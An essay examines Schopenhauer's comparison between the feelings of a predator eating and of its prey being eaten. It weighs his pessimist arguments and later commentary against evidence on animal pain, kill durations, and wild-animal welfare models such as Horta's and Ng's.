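# Schopenhauer's comparison of the animal that eats with the animal that is eaten

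## What Schopenhauer wrote and how it fits his pessimism

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) was a German philosopher who taught that a single blind striving, which he called the will, underlies everything in the world and appears as separate individuals. He is the best-known defender of philosophical pessimism, the view that life is not worth living, or that it would be better if the world did not exist.

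Schopenhauer published the first volume of his main work, *The World as Will and Representation*, at the end of 1818 and the second, a set of supplementary essays, in 1844. *Parerga and Paralipomena*, two volumes of shorter essays and remarks, followed in 1851. Chapter 12 of its second volume adds to his earlier treatment of the suffering of the world. In §149, he wrote that anyone who wants to check quickly the claim that the pleasure in the world outweighs the pain, or at least balances it, should compare what an animal feels while it eats another with what the animal being eaten feels.

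Schopenhauer makes the comparison in a single sentence and does not state the result, which he plainly thought obvious. Writers on animal suffering and on the ethics of having children, including David Benatar, have since taken up the comparison.

### The wording and the target

Schopenhauer tells the reader to compare "die Empfindung des Thieres, welches ein anderes frißt, mit der dieses andern", the feeling of the animal that eats another with the feeling of that other. The English translations agree on the sense but differ in tone. T. Bailey Saunders, in the Victorian selection that Project Gutenberg put online in 2004 as *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, describes two animals, "one of which is engaged in eating the other". R. J. Hollingdale calls the comparison "a quick test of the assertion", and people still repeat the phrase. E. F. J. Payne uses "devouring", which is stronger than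 *fressen*, the ordinary German verb for the way animals eat.

The noun *Empfindung*, which means a feeling or sensation, matters more than the verb. Schopenhauer was asking what the two animals feel during the encounter. He left out anything else that might be at stake, such as the years of life the prey loses or the cubs the predator will feed.

Schopenhauer aimed the comparison at the claim that pleasure outweighs pain, or at least equals it. It counts against both versions of the claim only if the eaten animal's pain is greater than the eater's pleasure. If the two were equal, an optimist could give up the first version and still hold the second.

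### What the eater gains

Just before the comparison, Schopenhauer attacked Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the philosopher who had argued that this is the best of all possible worlds. Leibniz treated evil as an absence of good, much as cold is an absence of heat. Schopenhauer thought this was backwards. He held that we feel pain directly and that pleasure is the absence, because all satisfaction is the fulfilment of some desire or the end of some pain. He added that this explains why pleasures usually fall short of what we expected while pains exceed it, and then offered the comparison as a test.

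Byron Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain* (2021), calls this doctrine the negativity thesis and finds two claims in it. The first is that pleasure is nothing but the ending of a want. The second is that we feel pain directly but notice painlessness only by contrast with a pain that has gone. Schopenhauer drew his evidence mostly from everyday life. People feel where the shoe pinches but not the health of the rest of the body, and they learn what youth and freedom were worth by losing them.

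Schopenhauer often used food as an illustration. He wrote that a mouthful stops existing for our feelings once we swallow it. In a passage on old age, included in the German selection *Die Kunst, am Leben zu bleiben*, he argued that old people have no reason to mourn the pleasures they can no longer enjoy, because every pleasure only satisfies a need, and nobody pities a man who cannot go on eating after dinner.

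On the negativity thesis, the eater gains nothing that could offset the prey's suffering. Suppose that a tiger's hunger amounts to *h* units of pain, and that its prey suffers *p* units in being eaten. The meal only brings the tiger from −*h* back to zero, so the felt total of the whole episode is −*h* − *p*. An optimist would add some pleasure *g* for the tiger and ask whether it is greater than *p*, but on this thesis there is no separate *g* to add. A tiger that enjoys its food more would not improve the total, because Schopenhauer held that great joys come only after great misery, so its hunger must have been worse.

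Simmons objects that a person eating a delicious meal savours each bite, rather than sitting back afterwards to reflect on how good it was. He adds that we can enjoy things we never wanted, such as a food we had not tried before. Eduard von Hartmann, himself a pessimist, had already objected in 1869 that we can feel pleasure directly, and many commentators have repeated this objection.

David Bather Woods gives the fullest reply in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer’s Compensation Argument for Pessimism*. He argues that even if a taste is immediate, its pleasantness is not, because it depends on recognising the want that has just ended. That want is so recent that the diner can hardly help making the contrast. If the pleasantness were immediate, every bite of good food would please us, and sometimes not even the first one does. Schopenhauer would have to say that a diner who savours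 food for a long time keeps the pleasure going by continuing to reflect on the want. For food the diner has never tried, Bather Woods allows that no earlier desire is necessary. It is enough that the diner compares having the food with lacking it. He concedes that these examples challenge the thesis and that answering them on Schopenhauer's behalf takes some elaborate work.

The reply is ingenious, but it fits humans much better than other animals. In the same essay as the comparison, Schopenhauer denied that animals have anything like our powers of reflection and memory. He thought an animal in pain suffers as though for the first time, however often it has happened before. If pleasantness depends on recalling or imagining a want, then an animal that lives wholly in the present should get almost no pleasure from its food. Yet Schopenhauer also wrote that an animal's enjoyment reaches it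 "whole and unimpaired", because it has not used any of it up in looking forward. These views are hard to reconcile, so the negativity thesis only weakly supports the comparison in the one case where he applied it to animals. The comparison is stronger if it rests on the simpler claim that being eaten hurts much more than eating pleases, whatever pleasure turns out to be.

### An argument that needs no weighing

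Schopenhauer had another argument for pessimism, and it makes the comparison look rather odd. It appears in chapter 46 of the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*. Evil, he argued there, can never be made good by any good that exists beside it or after it. If thousands had lived in happiness, that would not take away the anguish and death-agony of a single individual, and my well-being today does not undo what I suffered before. Simmons calls this the compensation argument. Applied to the world as a whole, it runs:

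1. If it is at least as good for a world to exist as not to exist, then that world contains no uncompensated evils.
2. Our world contains uncompensated evils.
3. Therefore it would be better if our world did not exist.

A parallel argument about individual lives holds that a life worth living would contain no uncompensated evils, that every life contains some, and that therefore no life is worth living.

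Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise, that a good can't make up for an evil. Schopenhauer's reason was that my future pleasures fill their own time, just as my present pain fills its own. In the margin of a notebook he went further, and said that when pleasure and pain come at different times, it makes no difference whether they occur in one consciousness or in two. The usual explanation of the premise, which Simmons finds in Christopher Janaway and others, is the negativity thesis: pleasures are empty and without value, so they cannot make up for anything. Simmons rejects this as a reading of the chapter. Schopenhauer did not mention the negativity of pleasure when he gave his reason.

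On Simmons's reading, a good can compensate for an evil only if the same person experiences both at the same time. Pleasures at other times can no more compensate for a present pain than another person's pleasures can. Simmons gives the example of a baby crying from hunger or teething. The baby has nothing good at that moment to set against the pain, and a happy adulthood forty years later cannot compensate for it, even though that happiness keeps its full value.

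Bather Woods goes back to the negativity thesis but drops the claim that pleasures are worthless. He starts from Schopenhauer's frequent use of financial language. Schopenhauer wrote that no good can *tilgen* an evil, a verb that means both "erase" and "pay off". A thief does not pay a debt to society just by ceasing to steal, and a child whose bullies stop is much better off but has not been compensated. Repayment and compensation both require something positive beyond the end of the harm. If every good is only the end of some evil, as Schopenhauer believed, then no good can pay off an evil.

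Neither reading fits all of the text easily. Schopenhauer insisted that the "mere existence" of evil settles the matter. On Simmons's account that is too strong, since a pain with a pleasure alongside it might be compensated. Simmons admits this and is prepared to say that Schopenhauer overstated his case. Bather Woods can take the phrase literally, but has to explain away the remarks about time. He suggests that they extend the argument from many people to the stages of one life and were never meant as its basis. That is possible, though the notebook entry reads more naturally as a reason. Simmons probably has the better account of what Schopenhauer said in that chapter, and Bather Woods the better account of how it might follow from the rest of Schopenhauer's philosophy.

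On both Simmons's and Bather Woods's readings, the eater's pleasure could not compensate for the pain of the eaten animal, even if the pleasure were ten times as great. For Simmons, this is because the pleasure and the pain are in different consciousnesses. For Bather Woods, it is because the pleasure is only the end of a hunger and so has no positive value to offset the pain.

### Why Schopenhauer weighed pleasure against pain at all

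The comparison is puzzling because it gives readers a quick way to settle a dispute that Schopenhauer had dismissed seven years earlier. In chapter 46 he called it "quite superfluous" to dispute whether the world contains more good or more evil, and added that his conclusion would hold even if there were a hundred times less evil than there is.

Schopenhauer was most likely arguing on the optimists' own terms. He could tell them that the balance of pleasure and pain is irrelevant, and then that they have got the balance wrong too. The wording of the sentence fits this explanation, because he presented the claim about pleasure and pain as someone else's assertion and addressed the test to whoever wants to check it. He argued in the same two steps elsewhere. In chapter 17 of the same volume, as Simmons notes, he wrote that the evils of the world ought not to exist even if the good far outweighed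 them.

But Schopenhauer meant the comparison seriously, not just as a debating move. Simmel (1907), in *Schopenhauer und Nietzsche*, put the absolute preponderance of suffering over happiness at the centre of Schopenhauer's picture of life, and much in the essay on suffering supports this reading. Schopenhauer asked his readers there to imagine, as nearly as they could, all the misery that the sun shines on in its course. He thought they would then admit that it would be better if the earth were as lifeless as the moon, an argument that appeals to the quantity of suffering. He seems to have been convinced that pain predominates, while also thinking that pessimism did not depend on that claim.

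On this reading, Schopenhauer could not rely on the negativity thesis and still claim to argue from common ground, because an optimist does not accept that pleasure is only the ending of pain. He would have to count the eater's pleasure as a real good, as great as the reader thinks it is, and trust that the eaten animal's pain is still greater.

### One will on both sides

The comparison also reflects a view of nature peculiar to Schopenhauer. In his metaphysics, the tiger and its prey are separate only as appearances of one will, and since nothing exists apart from this will, it has only itself to live on. In the essay on suffering, he wrote that he could explain the pain of animals only by the will to live satisfying its cravings "by feeding upon itself", in a scale of creatures that each exist at the expense of another. He thought that one could justify human suffering from a very high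 standpoint, because it can bring a person to turn against the will and so find release. Animals cannot find release in this way, so their pain does not serve that purpose.

Schopenhauer had worked out the idea long before, in the first volume of his main work. In §27 he described nature as a general struggle in which every creature takes its matter from another, and gave examples. The ichneumon wasp lays its eggs in the larvae of other insects. The most grotesque example is the Australian bulldog ant. If someone cuts it in two, the head bites the tail and the tail stings the head, and the fight can last half an hour. In §63 he concluded that the one who inflicts torment and the one who suffers it are at bottom the same, and that the will, not recognising itself, sinks its teeth into its own flesh.

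Even if eater and eaten are really one, the optimist cannot set the pleasure of one against the pain of the other. The will as Schopenhauer conceived it is blind and has no consciousness that could feel both, so only the individual animals feel anything. Simmons reports that Wilhelm Windelband made a related point in the 1870s. Windelband argued that asking whether the world holds more pleasure or more pain requires supposing a universal consciousness in which all feelings come together as one state. He meant this as a difficulty for anyone who tries to add up the world's feelings, and it applies to Schopenhauer's comparison as much as to the optimist's claim.

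The scene that comes closest to the comparison is in chapter 28 of the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*. Schopenhauer took it from Franz Junghuhn, a naturalist who explored Java. Junghuhn saw a plain covered with skeletons as far as the horizon and took it for a battlefield. The bones belonged to large turtles that come ashore there to lay their eggs. Packs of wild dogs roll the turtles onto their backs, tear off their belly plates and eat them alive. Often a tiger then attacks the dogs. Schopenhauer remarked that this happens thousands of times, year after year, and asked what the turtles had done to deserve it. His only answer was that this is how the will to live appears.

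Unlike the one-sentence test, the Java scene describes attacks that happen over and over, and the dogs in it may be eaten before they finish eating their prey.

### The comparison as an argument

Filled in, the comparison becomes a short argument with two premises:

1. When one animal eats another, the pain of the eaten outweighs the pleasure of the eater (the encounter premise).
2. Such an encounter fairly represents the balance of pleasure and pain in the world (the sampling premise).
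3. Therefore pain outweighs pleasure in the world, and the claim that pleasure outweighs pain or balances it is false.

Schopenhauer defended neither premise in the passage itself. He left the encounter premise to the reader's imagination, though how much a hunted animal feels is partly a question for biology. A few pages later, he made two claims that bear on the sampling premise. He supposed that few animals die a natural death, and that most live just long enough to reproduce before something eats them, if not sooner. He also thought that the pleasures and pains of animals have a narrow bodily basis, with food as one of the main items. If both claims are true, eating and being eaten account for a fair share of animals' pleasure and pain. He did not try to show that this share is representative of the whole, and the two claims are far from enough to establish it.

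The conclusion that there is more pain than pleasure does not yet amount to pessimism. To conclude that it would be better if the world did not exist, one must also assume that the world's value depends on the balance of pleasure and pain. Many optimists of the kind Schopenhauer had in mind would grant this assumption, since they defended the world by appealing to that balance, but someone who values knowledge or beauty for its own sake need not accept it.

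Schopenhauer's comparison can also be read as making a weaker claim. He offered it as a quick check, and it can be read as aimed at people who look at a thriving natural world and think of the animals that are feeding, but forget the animals being eaten. On this reading, the comparison points to a large and familiar class of cases in which one animal gets pleasure by causing another agony, and the optimist has to explain how pleasure and pain could still balance overall. It is not meant to prove that pain predominates. This reading still needs the encounter premise but not the sampling premise, because such encounters only have to be common. An optimist who answers that animals spend most of their hours neither eating nor being eaten has a reply to the stronger version of the argument, but still has to explain what animals experience during those hours.

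## Whether the pain of being eaten outweighs the pleasure of eating

On either reading, Schopenhauer's comparison needs the encounter premise. The premise could mean that the worst moment of the prey's death is worse than the best moment of the predator's meal is good, or that the whole death is worse than the whole meal is good. The second version also depends on how long each lasts. The usual way to get a total is to multiply intensity by duration, so that ten minutes of pain at strength 6 count the same as an hour at strength 1. The total matters most here because the optimist's claim is about the balance of pleasure and pain, though the peak probably comes to mind first.

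*Hunting Success in the Spotted Hyena* (Smith and Holekamp, 2023) describes a kill that Smith watched in Kenya. At 6.30 in the morning, a lone male hyena pulled down a wildebeest about three times his weight, and shortly afterwards he began to disembowel her. At 6.36 she got to her feet and pushed him away with her horns. She died at about 6.45. By 7.00 the hyena had eaten nearly a third of his own body weight. The dying and most of the eating each took about fifteen minutes, so the premise is true of this kill if the wildebeest's suffering was more intense than the hyena's pleasure.

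### Putting two animals on one scale

Researchers can partly compare pain and pleasure within a single animal by looking at the trade-offs it makes. A hungry rat will cross an electrified grid to reach food, and an experimenter can turn up the current until the rat refuses. That current shows roughly how much pain cancels the attraction of the meal, at least as far as the rat's behaviour goes.

No choice experiment can compare a hyena's pleasure in eating with a wildebeest's pain in being eaten, because neither animal ever has to choose between the two experiences. The comparison has to rest on an assumption instead, such as that animals with similar nervous systems have similar ranges of feeling. This assumption is fair for two large mammals but poor for a frog and a fly. Even where it holds, we still don't know how the greatest pleasure compares with the worst pain.

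A thought experiment can fill some of this gap. Suppose you must live through both experiences, first as the hyena and then as the wildebeest, and then wake up unharmed in your own life. The alternative is half an hour of dreamless sleep. Most people would surely choose the sleep, which implies that they judge the pain to outweigh the pleasure. In this test the same person feels both the pleasure and the pain, and the comparison leaves out the loss of life because you wake up afterwards.

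The problem is that a human makes the choice, and is likely to imagine the disembowelling with a human's horror and the raw liver with a human's palate. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, complained in *Darwinism* (1889) that we credit animals with feelings they do not have because the mere sight of blood and torn limbs is painful to us. A choice made in advance also reflects how much we dread an experience, which can differ a lot from how bad it turns out to be. The test is decent evidence when the gap between pain and pleasure is large, but it can't settle close cases.

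### One meal against a whole life

Some of the comparison's force probably comes from what the animals stand to gain or lose, apart from what they feel. The hyena stands to gain a meal, and the wildebeest stands to lose every year she has left. Schopenhauer left those years out, and as a pessimist he could hardly have counted them as a loss, because losing a life is a loss only if the life was worth having. An optimist may count them, but only by assuming that they would have been good.

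Biologists have paid more attention to the unequal stakes. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) called this inequality the life-dinner principle, after Aesop's remark that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses the race dies and has no more young, while a fox that loses goes hungry but can try again, and may breed before it starves even if it often fails. Dawkins and Krebs argued that a mutation that makes an animal lose these races might therefore last longer among foxes than among rabbits. If nothing else differs between the two species, selection should improve the rabbit's escape faster than the fox's pursuit.

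The principle is about traits such as running speed, but it might also apply to feelings. Fear and pain help animals avoid danger. If a mistake harms the rabbit much more than the fox, perhaps selection has made a rabbit's dread of foxes far stronger than a fox's enjoyment of eating rabbits.

This is weaker than it looks, because unequal stakes in one encounter do not guarantee stronger selection on the prey. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked out when they do. In their model each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, and a proportion *p* of them succeed. Hunting failure adds *b*/(*ap*) to the predator's death rate, where *b* measures how sensitive predators are to starvation. Selection is then stronger on prey than on predators only if

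*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*₂/*N*₁) × (*μ*₂/*μ*₁)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of prey and predators, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are their death rates from other causes. With one attack per unit of time, a success rate of one half, and *μ*₁ equal to *μ*₂, *b* must be below 0.25 if predators are as numerous as prey. If there are a hundred prey to each predator, the limit falls to 0.0025, so even a slight sensitivity to starvation reverses the result. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often heavily, so a given rabbit may seldom meet a fox even though each fox has to keep meeting rabbits.

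Even if selection on prey were always stronger, that would tell us little about what prey feel after capture. Selection acts on a feeling only through its effects on behaviour, and so on the number of young. Fear makes a rabbit hide, and the pain of a bite may make it struggle or, if it gets away, rest the injured leg. Once a fox has pinned the rabbit and it cannot escape, pain can no longer help it. It will leave no more young whether it dies in agony or in a stupor, so selection neither makes the pain severe at that stage nor removes it. What the rabbit feels then is a by-product of a nervous system that evolved through the attacks and injuries its ancestors survived.

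### Evidence that prey suffer less than people imagine

Wallace thought that being eaten hardly hurts. He argued that quick violent deaths are painless, even in humans, whose nerves he took to be more susceptible to pain than those of most animals. His best-known witness was the missionary and explorer David Livingstone, whom a lion seized by the shoulder and shook. Livingstone reported "a sort of dreaminess" without pain or terror, although he was aware of everything happening, and he likened it to being partly under chloroform. Wallace also cited the mountaineer Edward Whymper, who fell several hundred feet near the Matterhorn and felt repeated blows but no pain. Wallace reasoned that carnivores hunt because they are hungry, so they soon devour what they catch, and an "almost painless death" follows the first shock.

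But Livingstone's lion did not eat him, and survivors can describe only attacks that stopped early, which are the ones that least resemble being eaten. Wallace also gave no evidence that animals feel pain less than humans do. The belief was common at the time, and *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke, 2014) shows that some people ranked humans by sensitivity to pain as well. The American neurologist Silas Weir Mitchell asserted in 1892 that neither "the savage" nor the lower animals felt pain as acutely as civilised people, and others had used similar rankings to make light of the suffering of slaves.

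Later studies support Wallace better than his own anecdotes do. Henry Beecher, an American army doctor in Italy during the Second World War, questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers. He reported in *Pain in men wounded in battle* (1946) that each had one of five kinds of severe wound, such as a compound fracture or a penetrated chest or abdomen, and that all were clear-headed and not in shock. According to the history site Points, he questioned them within twelve hours of injury, and 32 percent reported no pain and another 25 percent only slight pain. About three-quarters did not ask for pain relief.

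Beecher's explanation does not apply to prey, though. As Bourke (2013) recounts in *What Is Pain?*, Beecher suggested that a wound took a soldier out of danger and into the safety of a hospital, but a wounded wildebeest has no such refuge. Beecher also noticed that a man who felt nothing from a terrible wound would still protest at a clumsy injection. If so, these men could still feel pain from a new injury, and an animal that a hyena is eating receives new injuries the whole time.

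Melzack, Wall and Ty (1982), in *Acute Pain in an Emergency Clinic*, found a similar effect in civilians. Of 138 alert and coherent patients, 51 (37 percent) said they had felt no pain when they were injured. Most of these began to hurt within an hour, but many prey animals die faster than that, so a painless interval could in principle cover the whole death. However, a pain-free period was less common after deeper injuries such as fractures, crushes and stabs (28 percent of 86 patients) than after injuries only to the skin (53 percent of 46), and being eaten causes deep injuries. The study also excluded anyone in shock or with a life-threatening injury, so none of its patients were in the condition of an animal being torn open.

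Experiments on rats suggest how danger might suppress pain. Lester and Fanselow reported in 1985 that exposure to a cat makes rats less sensitive to pain, and that the effect depends on opioids, the body's own morphine-like substances. *Recruitment time of conditioned opioid analgesia* describes an experiment in which rats were returned to a place where they had earlier received foot shocks. After 90 seconds there, they were slower to flick their tails in a standard test of pain. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, prevented the effect. Suppressing pain in danger makes evolutionary sense, since an animal that stops to nurse a wound while a predator is near will probably not get away.

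Many captured animals, then, probably feel less pain than their wounds suggest, but how much less is unclear. A slower tail flick doesn't show that an animal would feel nothing while a predator eats its intestines. A wildebeest that takes fifteen minutes to die has plenty of time for opioids to act, whereas a rabbit ambushed by a fox may have only seconds. And in these experiments danger dulled the pain, so an animal whose pain is dulled this way is probably terrified. Livingstone lost his fear along with his pain, but there is no good reason to think that prey usually do.

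### Quick kills and slow ones

How long a prey animal suffers depends a great deal on the predator. Spotted hyenas have no special killing bite. They run an animal down, grab it and disembowel it. Smith and Holekamp cite Hans Kruuk's 1972 field research, which found that the prey died between half a minute and 13 minutes after capture.

A boa constrictor is much faster. *Snake constriction rapidly induces circulatory arrest in rats* reports an experiment in which boas constricted anaesthetised rats fitted with instruments. The rats' heart rate fell to nearly half within 60 seconds, and their blood pressure collapsed. The snakes squeezed for six and a half minutes on average, but a conscious animal would not stay awake for most of that. Scott Boback, who led the study, told National Geographic (2015) that a well-placed squeeze makes the prey pass out within seconds, because the heart can no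 longer push blood against the pressure. Since the rats were already anaesthetised, this is an inference from their circulation, but a reasonable one. It implies that an animal can feel almost nothing for most of a death that looks slow.

Other predators kill at intermediate speeds, or at speeds that depend on the prey. Lions and leopards typically suffocate their prey with a bite to the throat, as *Artificial eyespots on cattle reduce predation by large carnivores* notes. Falcons stun large prey with a strike of the feet and then kill it quickly with the beak, while hawks and eagles hold large prey down and kill it slowly, according to a survey of hunting methods in *Diet of Mesozoic toothed birds*. Some hawks and eagles begin to feed while the prey is still alive but can no longer fight back. People seldom see this part of a hunt in the wild, and *Predatory Functional Morphology in Raptors*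 describes it as greatly understudied. Few predators have reliable data on how long their prey takes to die, so nobody can say what the average is.

An animal may also suffer from fear before it is caught. Hyenas may chase their prey for anywhere from 75 metres to 4 kilometres, and the longest chases take four or five minutes at the hyenas' top speed of 50 to 60 kilometres an hour. There is a stronger evolutionary reason to expect distress during the chase than after capture, because fear can still save the animal. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010), in *Predation Risk and Behavioral Life History*, write that it is generally good to be afraid, since the risk of predation is everywhere. The chase may hurt less than the bite, but a long one probably adds minutes of terror to a kill that would otherwise be short.

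About two-thirds of hyena hunts fail, and the rate is similar for wolves, cheetahs and lions. Most of the animals that escape are presumably frightened but unhurt. Some will be wounded, though, and suppression may only delay their pain, as it did for the emergency patients. Predation causes their suffering too, but Schopenhauer's comparison leaves it out because it covers only animals that are eaten.

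### What the eater gets

Animals almost certainly enjoy food. Rats, apes and human babies all lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and a rat that has just eaten its fill responds less positively to the same sugar. The pleasure seems to depend on hunger but to be distinct from its relief, which is hard to reconcile with the negativity thesis. A hungry hyena eating a fresh carcass probably enjoys both the taste and the relief from hunger, and perhaps some hours of contentment afterwards.

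The work of hunting and the failed hunts count against this. A hyena that kills on one hunt in three has usually gone hungry and run hard for nothing before it eats. Wallace, who wanted to show that animals are happy, said that they hardly feel hunger in the excitement of looking for food. If that is right, the hyena suffers little during failed hunts, but its meal also relieves less suffering.

Shared kills make a bigger difference, and they count in the optimist's favour. Kruuk recorded 35 hyenas finishing an adult zebra in 36 minutes. If all of them ate throughout, they ate for a total of 1,260 minutes. If the zebra took 13 minutes to die, the longest time in Kruuk's range, its pain would have to be about 97 times as intense as the average hyena's pleasure for the totals to balance, not counting the fear of the chase. It may have been, since people who have been in extreme pain often say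 that no pleasure comes near it. But a ratio of 97 is far from obvious, and the comparison looked obvious only because Schopenhauer described one animal eating one other.

The real figure for the hyenas is lower, since up to 56 of them may compete for the same carcass and the low-ranking ones often have to wait until the others have had their fill. The compensation argument would make the sum irrelevant, but the optimist has not accepted it.

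### Where the premise holds

The premise is most secure when a predator, alone or with few others, starts eating a large mammal or bird that is still alive. The hyena and the wildebeest are a clear case, and a hawk eating a live pigeon is probably another. Even if fear halved the wildebeest's pain, fifteen minutes of terror and injury would very likely outweigh the pleasure of fifteen minutes of eating.

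It is doubtful that the pain of being eaten outweighs the pleasure of eating when death comes quickly. A rat that loses consciousness a few seconds after a boa seizes it may feel terror and pain only for those seconds, while the boa then has a large meal to swallow and digest. The rat's suffering at its worst may still be more intense than any pleasure the boa feels, but either could be greater in total, depending partly on how much a snake enjoys anything. The balance is also uncertain when a falcon stuns its prey on impact, or when a large pack feeds on one carcass, even if the prey died slowly.

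A bird that lives on insects kills many of them to fill its stomach once, so if insects feel pain at all, even a small amount in each could add up to more than the bird's pleasure.

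## Whether one encounter can stand for the whole of nature

Even if the pain of the eaten outweighed the pleasure of the eater in every kill, Schopenhauer could draw a conclusion about the world only if such encounters were representative of it. The obvious objection is that they are not. He compares one of the worst moments of the prey's life with an ordinary good moment of the predator's, and leaves out every other hour of both lives. He also leaves out meals that cause no animal to suffer, such as the twigs a deer browses on and presumably enjoys.

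### Ten minutes against three years

The hours that Schopenhauer's comparison leaves out could matter a great deal. Suppose a deer lives for three years, is awake for 16 hours a day and finds every waking minute mildly pleasant, which adds up to about 1.05 million good minutes. Wolves then take ten minutes to kill it. To cancel out the rest of its life, each of those minutes would have to be, on average, about 105,000 times as intense as a good one. They may be that intense, but we can't establish that from the encounter alone.

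For an animal eaten after two days, the same calculation gives a factor of only 192, which is easy to believe. Few people would agree to be eaten alive for ten minutes in return for two mildly pleasant days, though some might for three pleasant years.

The result also depends heavily on how pleasant the deer's life was. If hunger, cold and parasites cancelled 99 percent of its pleasure, the factor would fall from 105,000 to about 1,050. If they cancelled all of it, the deer's life would have been no good to it even before the wolves arrived. The balance of pleasure and pain therefore depends mostly on how long prey animals live and what their ordinary days are like, and Schopenhauer's comparison leaves out both.

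### How many die for each predator

Schopenhauer described one eater and one eaten, but a predator eats many animals in its life. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about wild-animal suffering, made this point in *Why Vegans Should Care about Suffering in Nature* (2015), addressing vegans who object to human hunting but not to wolves. He estimated that the average wolf kills about 20 deer a year, then quoted Schopenhauer's comparison. If each deer takes ten minutes to die, that is 200 minutes of dying a year. A wolf that is awake for 16 hours a day has about 350,000 waking minutes a year. Even if the wolf enjoyed every one of them, the deer's suffering would outweigh that enjoyment if it were about 1,750 times as intense.

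But counting more deaths also means counting more lives. If the 20 deer each had three mildly pleasant years, they had 21 million good minutes in total, and the factor needed to cancel them is still about 105,000. Tomasik warned readers not to take the quotation literally, because it neglects what the prey enjoyed before it died.

Sharing a kill changes the single encounter more than the yearly total. If a pack of six wolves kills 120 deer a year, six wolves eat from each deer, but 20 deer still die per wolf. Pack hunting helps the optimist's case only if wolves that share waste less meat or enjoy their food more in company.

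A blue whale is at the other extreme, since it can swallow millions of krill in a day. Suppose it swallows ten million, each krill suffers for one minute, and the whale feels pleasure for all 960 of its waking minutes. The krill's total suffering would then be greater even if it were only about a ten-thousandth as intense as the whale's pleasure. But if krill feel nothing, the meal causes no suffering. Nobody knows whether krill feel anything, so we can conclude very little from the large ratio.

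### Animals that die young

The animal that dies after two days is much more typical than the deer. Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, has used this fact as the basis for the best-known argument that suffering predominates. In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) quoted Schopenhauer's comparison and called it simple and not very rigorous, since animals have other sources of pleasure and pain. But he thought it was on the right track, because animals suffer when they lack resources and when other animals use them as resources, and evolution keeps producing more animals than the resources can support.

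If a population stays the same size, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed. Animals that have few young and look after them can keep many of them alive, but most species have large numbers of young and give them little or no care, a strategy biologists call r-selection. Many fish, amphibians and invertebrates lay thousands or even millions of eggs, so nearly all their young must die before breeding. Horta argued that these young typically starve or get eaten soon after they begin to feel anything, and so experience the pain of dying and almost nothing good. Since the young that die this way vastly outnumber the survivors, he concluded that suffering far outweighs happiness in nature.

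If Horta is right, Schopenhauer's single encounter represents nature better than it seems to, because most animals would live so briefly that a painful death makes up a large part of their lives. The comparison might even make nature look better than it is, since one of its two animals has lived long enough to hunt.

Horta conceded that many of the young die before they are sentient, that some die very quickly, and that others live long enough to enjoy something. But he argued that the numbers are so large that even mild suffering adds up. He had illustrated this in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010) with the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. He assumed that a million cod lay two million eggs each, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one in ten chance that young fish are sentient, and that, if they are, each suffers for ten seconds as it dies.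 The expected total is 200 billion seconds of suffering, or more than 6,300 years, every time the cod spawn.

That seems less overwhelming once we count the adults. If cod spawn once a year, a million adults live a total of a million years between spawnings. To outweigh their enjoyment, the suffering of the dying would have to be about 158 times as intense as that enjoyment is on average. Horta also assumed that every cod lays eggs, including the males, and correcting this doubles the factor to about 316. Such a factor is quite believable, so the argument survives, but it needs a claim about intensity as well as a count of deaths. Ten seconds of suffering per death may also be too low an estimate. It suits a larva that is swallowed whole, but many larvae starve, which takes much longer and presumably hurts less at any one moment.

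The doubt about sentience is harder to resolve. Fishes and invertebrates are the most abundant wild animals, and *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites recent reviews that find many of them more likely to be sentient than people commonly believe. But the evidence is still sparse, and evidence that adult fish feel pain does not show that newly hatched fish do.

### Ng's model and its correction

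In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to show from evolutionary theory alone that suffering must predominate. Horta and Tomasik both cited his result. Ng divided the animals of a species into those that reproduce, each of which gets an amount of enjoyment *E*, and those that fail to, each of which gets an amount of suffering *S*. There are *n* failures for every success, and *n* is greater than 1. Producing feelings uses some of an organism's resources, perhaps energy, and Ng in effect wrote *c* for the amount used by enjoyment and *d* for the amount used by suffering.

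He assumed that enjoyment and suffering depend on cost in the same way, and that each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the one before. In mathematical terms, the functions are symmetrical and concave. He also assumed that evolution makes the gap between the feelings of success and failure as wide as it can for a given total cost. A species has to pay for suffering in *n* animals but for enjoyment in only one, so the best division of costs satisfies

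*n* × *E*′(*c*) = *S*′(*d*)

Here *E*′ and *S*′ are the amounts of enjoyment and suffering produced by the last unit of resources devoted to each. The last unit devoted to suffering must produce *n* times as much feeling as the last unit devoted to enjoyment, which happens only if fewer resources go to feeling in each failure than in each success. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys. Ng argued from a diagram that this reduction could never make up for the greater number of failures, so total suffering, *nS*, would always exceed enjoyment, *E*.

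Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the reduction can be large enough for total enjoyment to exceed total suffering. If feeling grows as cost to the power of ¾, which fits all of Ng's assumptions, the equation gives *E* = *n*³*S*. With ten failures for each success (*n* = 10), the successful animal enjoys a thousand times as much as each failing one suffers, and total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. Other powers give different results. The table counts the suffering of one failing animal as 1.

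| Feeling grows as cost to the power of | Enjoyment of one success | Suffering of ten failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ¾ | 1,000 | 10 |
| ½ | 10 | 10 |
| ⅓ | about 3.2 | 10 |

Ng's conclusion follows under the stricter condition that the square of each function is also concave, which in the table means any power below ½. Groff and Ng knew of no evidence on whether real animals meet this condition. They also tried a logarithmic function, because people's perception of a stimulus grows roughly with its logarithm. With this function, the answer depends on the resources a species can devote to feelings, and suffering tends to exceed enjoyment in species with more intense experiences. Groff and Ng concluded that the model leaves the question open.

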